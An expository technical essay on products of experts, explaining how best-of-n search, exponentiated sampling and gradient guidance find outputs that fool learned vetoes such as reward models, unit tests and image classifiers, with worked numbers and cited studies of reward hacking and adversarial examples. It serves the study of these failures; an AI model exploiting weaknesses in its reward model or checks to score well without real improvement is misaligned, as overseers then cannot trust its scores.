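# Optimization pressure on vetoing components in multiplicative combinations

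## Products of models and the power to veto

A product of experts is a probability distribution made by multiplying the scores of several models and rescaling the result so that it totals one. Such products are useful when an output has to meet several conditions at once, as when an image must look natural and also match its caption. Any model in the product can veto an output by scoring it at or near zero, because that pulls the whole product down however high the other scores are. But the vetoing model is usually learned and makes errors, so a procedure that searches for outputs with a high product can find ones that break the condition but that the model fails to veto. It is unclear whether adding more vetoing models, the obvious remedy, solves this problem.

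### Multiplying and averaging

The method got its name from Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*. Given models $p_1, \dots, p_m$ over the same set of possible outputs, the product assigns an output $x$ the probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x), \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x').$$

The constant $Z$ adds up the products for every possible output, which for images or sentences nobody can compute. But it is the same for all outputs, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and a search for high-scoring outputs can ignore it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

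$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i(x) - \log Z.$$

A score near zero has a large negative logarithm, so in a sum of logarithms the veto becomes a penalty that the other terms cannot easily offset. The factors can be any positive numbers, not just probabilities, as Hinton (2002) noted in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. A classifier's confidence can therefore serve as a factor. So can the rating $r(x)$ from a reward model (a network trained to predict how good people would find an output), once it is converted to the positive number $e^{r(x)}$.

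The older way of combining models is a mixture, a weighted average $\sum_i a_i p_i(x)$ with weights that add up to one. Sampling from a mixture is equivalent to picking one of the models at random and sampling from it alone, so an output is fairly likely if even one model gives it high probability. *Fisher meets Feynman* (2025) compares a product to "and", because it is large where all the factors are large, and a mixture to "or", because it is large where any one of them is.

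Suppose three models score an output at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The average is 0.6003 and the product is 0.00081. A second output that scores 0.6 on all three has almost the same average, 0.6, but its product is 0.216, about 267 times that of the first. Even perfect scores from the first two models would raise the first output's product only to 0.001.

Only a score of exactly zero is an absolute veto. Many neural networks never output exactly zero, and another factor can outweigh a score of 0.001 if it favours the same output by more than a thousand to one. The three scores above make the veto look safer than it is because none of them can exceed one, whereas probability densities and exponentiated ratings can.

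### Where products arise

Hinton wanted to model complicated data with simple parts. In a model of sentences, one expert could enforce agreement of tenses and another could enforce agreement in number between subject and verb. Each could be vague about everything else, since the product is sharper than any of its factors. A mixture cannot do this because averaging makes distributions vaguer.

Products also appear in bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set each party's utility to zero at the outcome with no deal, and proved that a few assumptions about rational and equally skilled bargainers single out the deal with the largest product of gains. In his example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods, and the largest product, 60, comes from a swap in which Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife, leaving Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. If Jack gave up the same three items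 for Bill's book alone, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but all of it would go to Bill, so the product would be zero.

Some writers apply the same rule inside a single agent with conflicting goals. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with other techniques that maximize a geometric average, which multiplies values instead of adding them. A part of the agent that gains nothing over its walk-away point then blocks the choice. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a composite agent as a weighted product of its parts, and compare averaging the parts to a lottery in which one part becomes dictator. They assume that every part gives every outcome positive probability, so no part in their theory has an absolute veto.

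In Nash's bargaining example, the rule is meant to protect Jack's gain. Nash assumes that both parties fully know each other's preferences, so the number that enters the product matches what Jack wants. In machine learning, however, there is always a gap between a learned veto's output and what the veto is meant to protect.

### The true constraint and the veto that estimates it

Suppose a designer wants a generator to propose only drug molecules that do not damage the liver. Nobody can evaluate this true constraint on a million candidates, so the designer trains a network on past laboratory results to estimate the probability that a molecule is safe, then multiplies the generator's distribution by that estimate. The network is the veto, and it can make two kinds of error. It may give a harmful molecule a score of 0.95 (a false acceptance) or a harmless one a score of 0.02 (a wrongful rejection).

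In a product of models, any other model can correct a false acceptance, since one low score is enough to reject the output. Only an enormous score from another model can offset a wrongful rejection. A designer who adds more vetoes to the product should therefore expect to lose more good outputs, and accepts this in the hope of letting fewer bad ones through.

A model that is accurate within its own domain can still cause wrongful rejections. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) considers one expert that is competent about shape and another about colour. An ordinary product multiplies in each expert's predictions everywhere, so the shape expert's poor predictions about colour also count. The paper adds that a better sampling procedure can make the samples match the product, but cannot correct a product that was the wrong target. Better sampling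 cannot correct false acceptances either. If the liver network gives a harmful molecule 0.95, a perfect sampler will produce that molecule at the rate set by the product.

According to *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a product of experts that contradict each other can assign almost no probability to the combination the designer wanted, and the generated images then show artifacts.

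One of Hinton's early demonstrations shows that a product can allow something absent from the data. Hinton fitted 15 experts to clusters of points arranged on a grid with one position empty. Each tight cluster lay where two elongated experts crossed, and the fitted model also generated points at the empty position. If the position was empty because of chance in sampling, the model generalized well. If points there were prohibited, the model made a mistake because none of its factors encoded the prohibition.

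*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the same gap in language models as one between a proxy reward, which the procedure can compute, and a gold reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Optimizing hard for an inaccurate proxy can lower the gold reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a learned reward model to get a high estimated reward without real improvement. An output that breaks the true constraint but still gets a high score from the veto is called a fooling output.

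### Four ways to use a product

The number of fooling outputs depends on both the veto and what the designer does with the product. The base distribution is the generator's distribution over outputs before any veto applies. Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring outputs compared with the base distribution. The four common procedures below appear in their usual order of increasing pressure.

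**Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no veto** draws outputs from the base distribution and discards those that fail. The remaining outputs keep their relative proportions from the base distribution, and an output that barely passes is as likely to be kept as one that passes easily. But if three independent vetoes each pass one output in ten, the designer needs about a thousand draws for every output kept. Zhang, Murtuza-Lanier and colleagues (2025) reject the method for images and video in *Product of Experts for Visual Generation* because the acceptance rate is close to zero.

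**Sampling with an exponent** uses the veto's graded score $v(x)$ instead of a yes or no, and raises it to a power:

$$p_w(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, v(x)^{w}.$$

With a reward model, $v(x) = e^{r(x)}$ and the second factor becomes $e^{w\,r(x)}$. According to Wang and colleagues, the veto has no effect at $w = 0$, so the result is the base distribution, while as $w$ grows without limit, only the highest-scoring outputs that the base distribution can produce remain.

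There is a good reason to raise the exponent. Suppose the base distribution makes output A 10,000 times as probable as output B, while the veto scores A at 0.001 and B at 0.9. With an exponent of 1, A still comes out about 11 times as probable as B, so the veto has failed to stop it. With an exponent of 2, B is 81 times as probable as A. But the exponent acts on outputs that pass comfortably, too. Between scores of 0.99 and 0.90 the preference is 1.1 to 1 at an exponent of 1, and about 6.7 to 1 at an exponent of 20. The designer wanted a firmer veto and also got a strong preference for whatever the veto scores highest, whether or not the extra score means anything. (A strict yes-or-no veto does not have this side effect, since zero and one stay the same at any positive power.)

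Sampling from such a distribution is hard in practice. A diffusion model builds an image by removing noise over many small steps, but the veto applies to the finished image. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains that the exact correction at each step depends on the average of $e^{w\,r}$ over the finished images that could follow from the current noisy one. Calculating this average typically requires compute-intensive gradients or trial completions, so practitioners approximate it.

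**Best-of-n search** draws $n$ outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls it perhaps the most widely used heuristic for steering a language model's answers after training. The draws already reflect the base distribution, so the score needs to contain only the vetoes. Pressure rises with $n$. If there are no ties, the winner among 99 draws outscores, on average, 99% of what the base distribution produces. The winner can only be so strange, because the generator had to produce it unaided. A softer version described by Wang and colleagues also draws $n$ outputs but picks one at random, with odds that favour higher scores. As $n$ grows, its results approach sampling with an exponent.

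**Gradient search** changes an output step by step in the direction that raises its score. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this direction is the sum of the gradients of the factors' log scores, each multiplied by that factor's exponent. The search can construct a high-scoring output even if the base distribution would almost never produce it. Only the base distribution's own term in the sum, if the designer includes it, limits this. With the right amount of random noise at each step, the same gradients produce samples from the product instead of maximizing it. Classifier guidance, which steers an image generator with a classifier's gradient, uses gradients in this way.

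The order is typical but not strict. Sampling with a very large exponent exerts more pressure than best-of-2, and best-of-a-million can exert more than a few small gradient steps. Real systems also mix the procedures. Zhang and colleagues built a system that follows noisy gradients from several image generators, repeatedly resamples its candidates according to scores from models that measure how well images match text, and outputs the candidate with the highest total score. Reinforcement learning can apply similar pressure during training by rewarding a generator for high scores until its distribution shifts.

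According to Hinton, multiplying experts makes up for their individual faults even if each one wastes a lot of probability on inappropriate outputs, "provided different experts waste probability in different regions." Hinton's training method encourages this by training the experts together and rewarding them for disagreeing about outputs that do not occur in the data. Designers who multiply a finished generator by finished classifiers skip that step, and can only hope that the classifiers' mistakes fall in different places. Under rejection sampling, a bad output must turn up by chance before it can get past the classifiers, whereas a gradient search can move towards the regions where their mistakes overlap. It is unclear whether adding another factor makes bad outputs less likely to get past the vetoes or only changes which ones do.

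## How sampling and search come to fool a veto

A base distribution multiplied by a single veto can produce outputs that fool the veto, even if the veto is accurate on average and the generator has no tendency to deceive.

### The score as truth plus error

Let $t(x)$ be the true score of an output, meaning the score a perfect veto would give it. For the liver network it is the actual probability that a molecule is safe, and we assume that this is never exactly zero. The learned score $v(x)$ is off by some factor, which logarithms turn into an added error $e(x)$:

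$$\log v(x) = \log t(x) + e(x).$$

If a molecule has a 1% chance of being safe and the network scores it at 0.95, then $\log t$ is −4.61, $\log v$ is −0.05 and the error is +4.55. Putting this sum into the formula for sampling with an exponent gives

$$p_w(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, t(x)^{w}\, e^{\,w\,e(x)}.$$

The exponent applies to the network's error as well as to the true value. If two molecules are equally common and equally safe, but the network overrates one by a factor of two, the sampler draws that one twice as often as the other at an exponent of 1 and about 1,000 times as often at an exponent of 10. Best-of-n search also selects on true value and error together, since it keeps the output with the highest $\log t + e$.

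Selection favours positive errors even if the errors average out to zero. *Goodhart's Curse*, an online essay on this effect, gives the example of an auction for an item worth 10 dollars to every bidder, where each bids that amount plus or minus a random error. No bidder overbids on average, but the winner probably has. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-n search. The more candidates there are, the more likely the winner's score is to greatly overstate its quality.

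Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of a gain in score is real when truth and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. In the notation above, each unit of increase in $\log v$ brings an average increase in $\log t$ of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the truth, 80% of any gain is real. More pressure is then inefficient but harmless, because the true score keeps rising. However, Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models to imitate a large one, which stood in for human judgement. As they optimized harder against the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

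The error could follow a normal distribution, under which extreme values are very rare. Of all outputs at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above. A very high sum of true value and error then most likely combines a moderate amount of each. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are less rare, and a very high sum usually comes from one extreme term. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, ever stricter selection eventually yields outputs that are no better on average than unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough, the true value grows without limit as selection gets stricter. The two reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed.

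The theorem may also fail because the error is not independent of the true value. It first appeared in a blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, and a reviewer objected that a proxy usually follows the goal in the ordinary situations it was made for but can become unrelated to it elsewhere. A counterexample in the same discussion shows how much this matters. True value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others, so the veto scores excellent outputs without error. But a very high score almost always belongs to a middling output with a large error, and the true value of the selected outputs does not rise above 1. If the error had the same standard deviation for all outputs, true value would grow without limit.

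A classifier's error $e(x)$ cannot be independent of $t(x)$. The classifier's score cannot exceed one, so $\log v$ cannot exceed zero and $e(x)$ cannot exceed $-\log t(x)$. Any positive error must therefore be small on a good output, but it can be large on a bad one.

### Why a failing veto draws the effort

Gradient search follows the slope of the log score, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla \log v(x) = \frac{\nabla v(x)}{v(x)}.$$

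Dividing by $v$ makes the slope steeper as the score nears zero. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.011 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69, over 60 times as much. For the earlier output with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, raising the lowest score to 0.01 would multiply the product by 10, far more than perfecting the other two could.

The pull has a limit in many classifiers, which compute $v = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ from a raw score $z$. The gradient of $\log v$ is then $(1-v)\nabla z$, which never exceeds $\nabla z$ in size because $v$ flattens out near zero. The gradient is almost equal to $\nabla z$ when $v$ is 0.001, a tenth of it at 0.9, and a thousandth at 0.999.

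Designers want this behaviour because it makes the search work on whatever is most wrong with the output. But $\nabla \log v$ is the sum of $\nabla \log t$ and $\nabla e$, and the search cannot separate the two terms. It will make a molecule safer if that raises the score fastest, and otherwise it will raise the network's safety rating without making the molecule safer.

### A yes-or-no veto

The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose 10% of the base distribution's outputs are good, and a yes-or-no veto passes 90% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 draws, it passes 90 good outputs and 9 bad ones, so about 9% of accepted outputs are bad, compared with 90% without the veto.

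Drawing more outputs does not change the 9%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a good output after drawing $N$ outputs and picking at random among those that pass:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Here $a$ is the chance that a single draw is good and passes (0.09), and $s$ is the chance that it passes at all (0.099). With 10 draws, the designer gets a good output 59% of the time, a bad one 6% of the time, and nothing 35% of the time. With 100 draws, something almost always passes, and the chance that it is good levels off at $a/s$, or 91%.

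Unit tests are vetoes of this kind, and they often miss errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write at least 200 programs for each problem in a standard benchmark, then ran the programs that passed the usual tests against a much larger set of hidden tests. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the usual tests and fail the hidden ones. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

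The 9% also depends on how common good outputs are. If only 1% of the base distribution were good, the same veto would pass 9 good outputs for every 9.9 bad ones, and 52% of accepted outputs would be bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing outputs that are bad as $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the share of good outputs in the base distribution, $\epsilon$ the veto's rate of false acceptance and $\rho$ the share of all outputs that pass. For a given $\epsilon$, this share rises as fewer outputs pass. In the paper's test of this on mathematics problems, human experts regraded answers that had passed, and the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed.

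Extra draws can therefore do harm across a mixed set of tasks, even though they do none on any single task, because they mostly add accepted outputs for the hard tasks, where a pass is least trustworthy. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when they treated computing time as free.

Real vetoes can be much worse than the one in this example. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. If 10% of the answers were correct, as in the example, 83% of those accepted would be wrong.

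### A scored veto

Now suppose the procedure uses a graded score. Genuine outputs make up 0.1 of the base distribution and score 0.9. Fooling outputs make up 0.0001 and score 0.999. All other outputs are bad, and they score so close to zero that we can ignore them. This veto is excellent by the usual standard. If it passed every output scoring above 0.5, it would let through about one bad output in 9,000, and only 0.1% of the outputs it accepted would be bad.

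With an exponent of $w$, the ratio of fooling to genuine outputs among the samples is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.999^{w}}{0.1 \times 0.9^{w}} = 0.001 \times 1.11^{w}.$$

At an exponent of 1, fooling outputs are 0.1% of the samples, the same as with the pass mark. Their share rises to 0.3% at an exponent of 10, 16% at 50, half at about 66, and 97% at 100. These exponents are high only because a classifier's scores bunch up just below one. If a reward model rated the fooling outputs two points higher than the genuine ones, the ratio of fooling to genuine outputs would grow by a factor of $e^{2}$ for each unit of exponent, and the two would be equally common at about 3.5.

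In best-of-n search a fooling output wins whenever one turns up among the draws:

| Draws ($n$) | Winner is genuine | Winner is a fooling output | Winner is another bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 70 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

The search's results improve up to about 70 draws and then get worse, while the winning score never falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. They proved that for best-of-n search and several related methods, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as pressure rises. It can therefore also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

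The example assumes that fooling outputs score higher than genuine ones. If the fooling outputs scored 0.85, more pressure would remove them. According to Iyengar, the success rate of a search that keeps the top scorer converges to the share of good outputs at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the share among all outputs that pass. For the scored veto above, none of the outputs at the top are good.

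Iyengar found both cases in real data, using a score that combines many weaker judgements. Choosing the answer with the highest score was correct on 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when the language-model judges chose. On a set of difficult science questions, the same method was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single call to one judge.

### Why rarity does not protect against gradient search

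The rarity of fooling outputs limits best-of-n search more than it limits sampling with an exponent. If fooling outputs fell from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion in the base distribution, best-of-n would need about a trillion draws to find one, up from about 10,000. The exponent at which half the samples are fooling outputs would rise only from 66 to 243.

Whether a gradient search fools the veto depends instead on how far away the nearest fooling output is and whether the score rises on the way there. In spaces with many dimensions, a very rare set of outputs can still lie close to almost every point. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved this for a toy task in which a classifier labels points on high-dimensional spheres. If the classifier gets even a small constant fraction of points wrong, most randomly chosen points have an error close by, no matter how the errors are arranged.

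Errors are farthest away on average when they form a single cap on one side of the sphere. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that covers even a small share of the surface must start near the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts about a tenth of a radius from the equator, and one that covers 0.01% starts about a sixth of a radius from it. Making the errors 100 times as rare therefore moves them only about 60% farther away. The networks trained on this task in the paper had errors nearly as far away as the theorem allows, so the nearby errors did not come from a particularly bad decision boundary.

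The theorem does not cover images and molecules, which do not lie on spheres. In the scored-veto example, a gradient search could also end at a genuine output if the slope led there. But the 1,000-to-1 advantage of genuine outputs in the base distribution would no longer help unless the search included that distribution as a factor.

### Which veto is weakest

When a product contains several vetoes, a search fools some before others. The weakest veto, which is not necessarily the least accurate, is the one whose score the search can wrongly raise with the smallest reduction in the other factors, including the base distribution.

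Suppose a designer multiplies a molecule generator's probabilities by the scores of two networks. The liver network is wrong about 10% of test molecules, and the solubility network, which predicts whether a molecule dissolves in water, is wrong about 1%. A candidate scores 0.01 on both, so raising either score to 0.9 multiplies the product by 90. The search would have to build a strange structure to fool the liver network, and the generator makes that structure ten million times less probable, so the product would fall. But the solubility network scores molecules with a common side group too high. Adding that group makes the molecule only ten times less probable and doesn't change the liver score, so the product rises ninefold. The solubility network is therefore the weaker veto, even though its error rate is a tenth of the liver network's.

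Whether the search uses the trick also depends on how much making the molecule truly soluble would reduce its probability. If the probability fell thirtyfold, the product would rise threefold, and the search would favor the trick. If it fell fivefold, the search would favor making the molecule soluble. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes the general point that under strong selection, the pressure goes to whichever term has "the best return on investment."

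A veto's weakness also depends on the search. If a gradient search leaves out the generator's own term, nothing keeps it away from strange structures, and the liver network could then be the weakest veto.

A veto can have high test accuracy and still be fooled by a search, because accuracy is averaged over typical outputs and the search has to find only one error that it can easily reach. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 dollars each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2 dollars. The other five would each lose 20 dollars, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100 dollars. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a losing action about 90% of the time.

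Accuracy is still relevant. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. However, their reward models all shared an architecture and a source of labels, and vetoes for different constraints have much less in common.

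### The base distribution as a restraint

The generator in this example protected the liver network by assigning the strange structure a low probability. A base distribution that stays in the product protects every veto this way, because an output unlike anything in the training data loses more from the base factor than it can gain from a veto's error.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, described image generation with a classifier as a product of experts and followed both gradients together:

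$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_k) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y \mid x_k) + \text{noise}.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards one that looks natural, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards one that the classifier confidently assigns to class $y$. According to the paper, earlier methods that amount to setting $\epsilon_1$ to zero produced unrecognizable images that the classifier still scored highly.

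Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, met the same problem in text. They steered a language model with the gradient of a small classifier, such as one for positive sentiment. Unrestrained, the text became improbable under the original model and soon turned unrealistic. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions and sampled each word from a weighted geometric average of the steered and original models' probabilities.

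Kwa and colleagues measured how strong this restraint can be. They searched strings of 133 tokens (words or word fragments) for ones that a reward model would rate highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, or roughly one chance in $10^{582}$. No feasible best-of-n search would draw it (Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 draws). A trained model would also gain little by producing the string occasionally. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, while favouring the original model's better-rated ordinary answers could raise it far more with a much smaller departure from that model.

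*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general argument that if large errors are improbable under some distribution, random draws from it will rarely produce them, even if nobody knows where the errors are. The source of such a distribution is less clear. A generator trained on ordinary data makes strange outputs improbable, but outputs that aren't strange can also fool a veto.

The rest look natural, so the base distribution doesn't suppress them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score can be badly wrong even close to the base distribution, and that optimization can exploit this by concentrating probability where the score is wrong. Its example is a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Long wrong answers are ordinary text, so a language model is unlikely to give them low probability.

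Image classifiers have similar blind spots. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) looked for inputs that fool a classifier and could plausibly occur in use. In one case, slightly thickening the bottom stroke of a handwritten digit and thinning the one above it changed the classifier's answer.

A natural-looking base distribution can even make a veto easier to fool. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, attack classifiers by sampling from a product of two experts. One gives high probability to images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, and the other to images similar to a given original. Traditional attacks measure similarity pixel by pixel. When they used a generative model for the second expert instead, the images changed more but still looked natural, and they fooled defended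 classifiers more often. Their formula has the same form as a designer's product of a generator and a veto, but their second expert keeps samples close to an original outside the chosen class. Nearly every success is therefore a fooling output, whereas in a designer's product fooling outputs share the probability with genuine ones.

Better generators may also make more convincing mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 language models on the programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues used, and measured how often each model's wrong programs passed the usual tests. This rate rose almost in step with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Weaker models still had more wrong programs among those that passed, because they wrote many more wrong ones. A designer who switches to a better generator therefore gets fewer bad outputs, but can no longer rely on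 the false acceptance rate measured with the old one.

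## Classifier guidance and images that fool the classifier

In classifier guidance, the base distribution is a diffusion model and the veto is an image classifier. The designer names a class, such as "leopard", and the classifier's gradient steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier assigns to that class. The true constraint is that the image shows a leopard. Anyone can check this by looking, so it is easier to tell than with drug molecules whether a search has met the constraint or only fooled the classifier.

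### How guidance works

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in images that have been mixed with random noise, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the model computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a normal distribution over slightly cleaner images, and the sampler draws the next image from it.

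Earlier researchers had guided diffusion models with classifiers on small images. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, did so on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They trained the classifier on noisy images, because during generation it has to judge images that are only partly finished. Each guided step has three parts:

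1. The diffusion model computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the current image.
2. The classifier computes the gradient $g = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$, the direction of change that raises the log-probability of class $y$ fastest.
3. The sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu + s\,\Sigma g$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

The shift by $\Sigma g$ comes from multiplying the two models. Over one small step, $\log p(y \mid x)$ is approximately linear in $x$, and a normal distribution multiplied by the exponential of a linear function is another normal distribution with the same covariance and a shifted mean.

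The number $s$ is the guidance scale. Multiplying the gradient of a logarithm by $s$ is the same as raising the probability to the power $s$, so the scale acts as the exponent from the first section, and the target is

$$p_s(x) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^{s}.$$

At a scale of 1, this is exactly the distribution of images in class $y$ by Bayes' rule, provided that both models are perfect. A larger scale favours images that the classifier labels more confidently. The sampler only approximates the target. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) explains that the distributions the guided steps follow at high noise differ from those that would come from adding noise to the desired images.

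### How researchers score the images

The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and record a list of internal features for each image instead of the final label. They then compare the two sets by their mean features $m$ and the covariances $C$ of those features:

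$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. A lower FID is better. FID rises if the generated images look wrong, and also if they look fine but are too similar to one another.

The Inception score is high if the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels cover all the classes, but variety within a class does not raise it. Precision measures realism as the share of generated images whose features fall among those of real images. Recall measures variety as the share of real images whose features fall among those of generated images. Dhariwal and Nichol call these metrics an imperfect proxy for sample quality.

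### More pressure gave better images

Dhariwal and Nichol first tried guidance on a generator trained without class labels. At a scale of 1, the classifier assigned the desired class a probability of around 50% for the finished images, but the images did not show that class. Scaling up the gradient fixed this and raised the classifier's probability to nearly 100%. When the desired class was Pembroke Welsh corgi, the images looked much more like corgis at a scale of 10.

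The table gives their scores on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, for that generator and for one that takes the class label as an input:

| Generator | Scale | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
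| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

If the classifier had been right about the images it scored at 50%, about half of them would have shown the class. Many were therefore false acceptances, and more pressure removed them, consistent with the earlier point that pressure removes fooling outputs that score lower than genuine ones. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 images from the unguided generator, one shows a corgi and scores 0.99, while 20 show other things but mistakenly score 0.5. At a guidance scale of 1, the mistakes outnumber the corgis by 10 to 1 and the average score is about 0.54. At a scale of 10, the corgis outnumber the mistakes by about 46 to 1. This example reproduces both of Dhariwal and Nichol's observations.

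Raising the scale cannot remove an image that fools the classifier into scoring it as high as a real corgi. Dhariwal and Nichol say that they could increase the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples, meaning images built to make a classifier err. We can't tell from the scores in the table whether that holds in general. For the generator with labels, FID got worse between scales 1 and 10 while the Inception score kept rising, which looks like the rise and fall in the earlier best-of-n example. But recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32 over the same range, so the loss of variety may explain the worse FID even if no images fooled the classifier.

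### Guidance as an attack on a classifier

An adversarial attack usually starts from an ordinary image and follows a classifier's gradient until the classifier assigns the wrong label, often after changes too small to see. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) points out that classifier guidance also follows a classifier's gradient, so it can be interpreted as an attempt to confuse the classifier.

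The earlier description of attacks by Zhang and colleagues as samples from a product of two experts makes the resemblance exact. A standard attack looks for an image $x$ that minimizes

$$c_1\, D(x, x_0) - c_2 \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $D$ measures distance from it, and $y$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues proved that running this minimization with the right amount of noise produces samples from

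$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto e^{-c_1 D(x, x_0)}\; p(y \mid x)^{c_2}.$$

If $D$ is squared distance, the first factor is a normal distribution centred on the original. The second factor is the one from classifier guidance, with $c_2$ as the guidance scale. When the first factor comes from a diffusion model, each step shifts the mean by the covariance times the classifier's gradient, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's method.

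The procedures therefore differ only in the other factor, which keeps an attacker's image close to one picture, such as a photo of a house cat, while a designer uses a general generator that can also produce leopards. Guidance then produces fooling images only to the extent that they are more probable under the generator than leopards are, or that following the gradient leads to them more directly.

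Collins and colleagues suggest that the base distribution may do little to rule out images that fool the classifier, because such images often differ only slightly from natural ones. The diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images, the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region that it labels "leopard", and slightly altered images of something else satisfy both. According to earlier work they cite, guidance with a classifier that has not been trained against such alterations typically produces coherent images that lack the requested class but that the classifier still assigns to it. Collins and colleagues illustrate how small the alterations can be with an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradient to produce misclassified images on purpose. The images it generates with and without that gradient are almost the same.

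Ho and Salimans also concluded that guidance might improve FID and the Inception score by fooling the image classifier that both scores depend on, too. The network that guides the sampler is not the one that computes the scores, but both were trained on ImageNet, and a pattern that fools one network often fools another. The Inception score is more vulnerable because it directly rewards confident labels. FID can also be misled, though less directly. If an altered image of a cat produces the features of a leopard inside the classifier, it counts towards matching the real leopards. A person looking at the images provides a more independent check.

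### Why ordinary training leaves the gradient free

Training rewards a classifier for giving the correct label a high probability. Guidance uses the slope of that probability, which can be badly wrong even when the probability is almost right everywhere.

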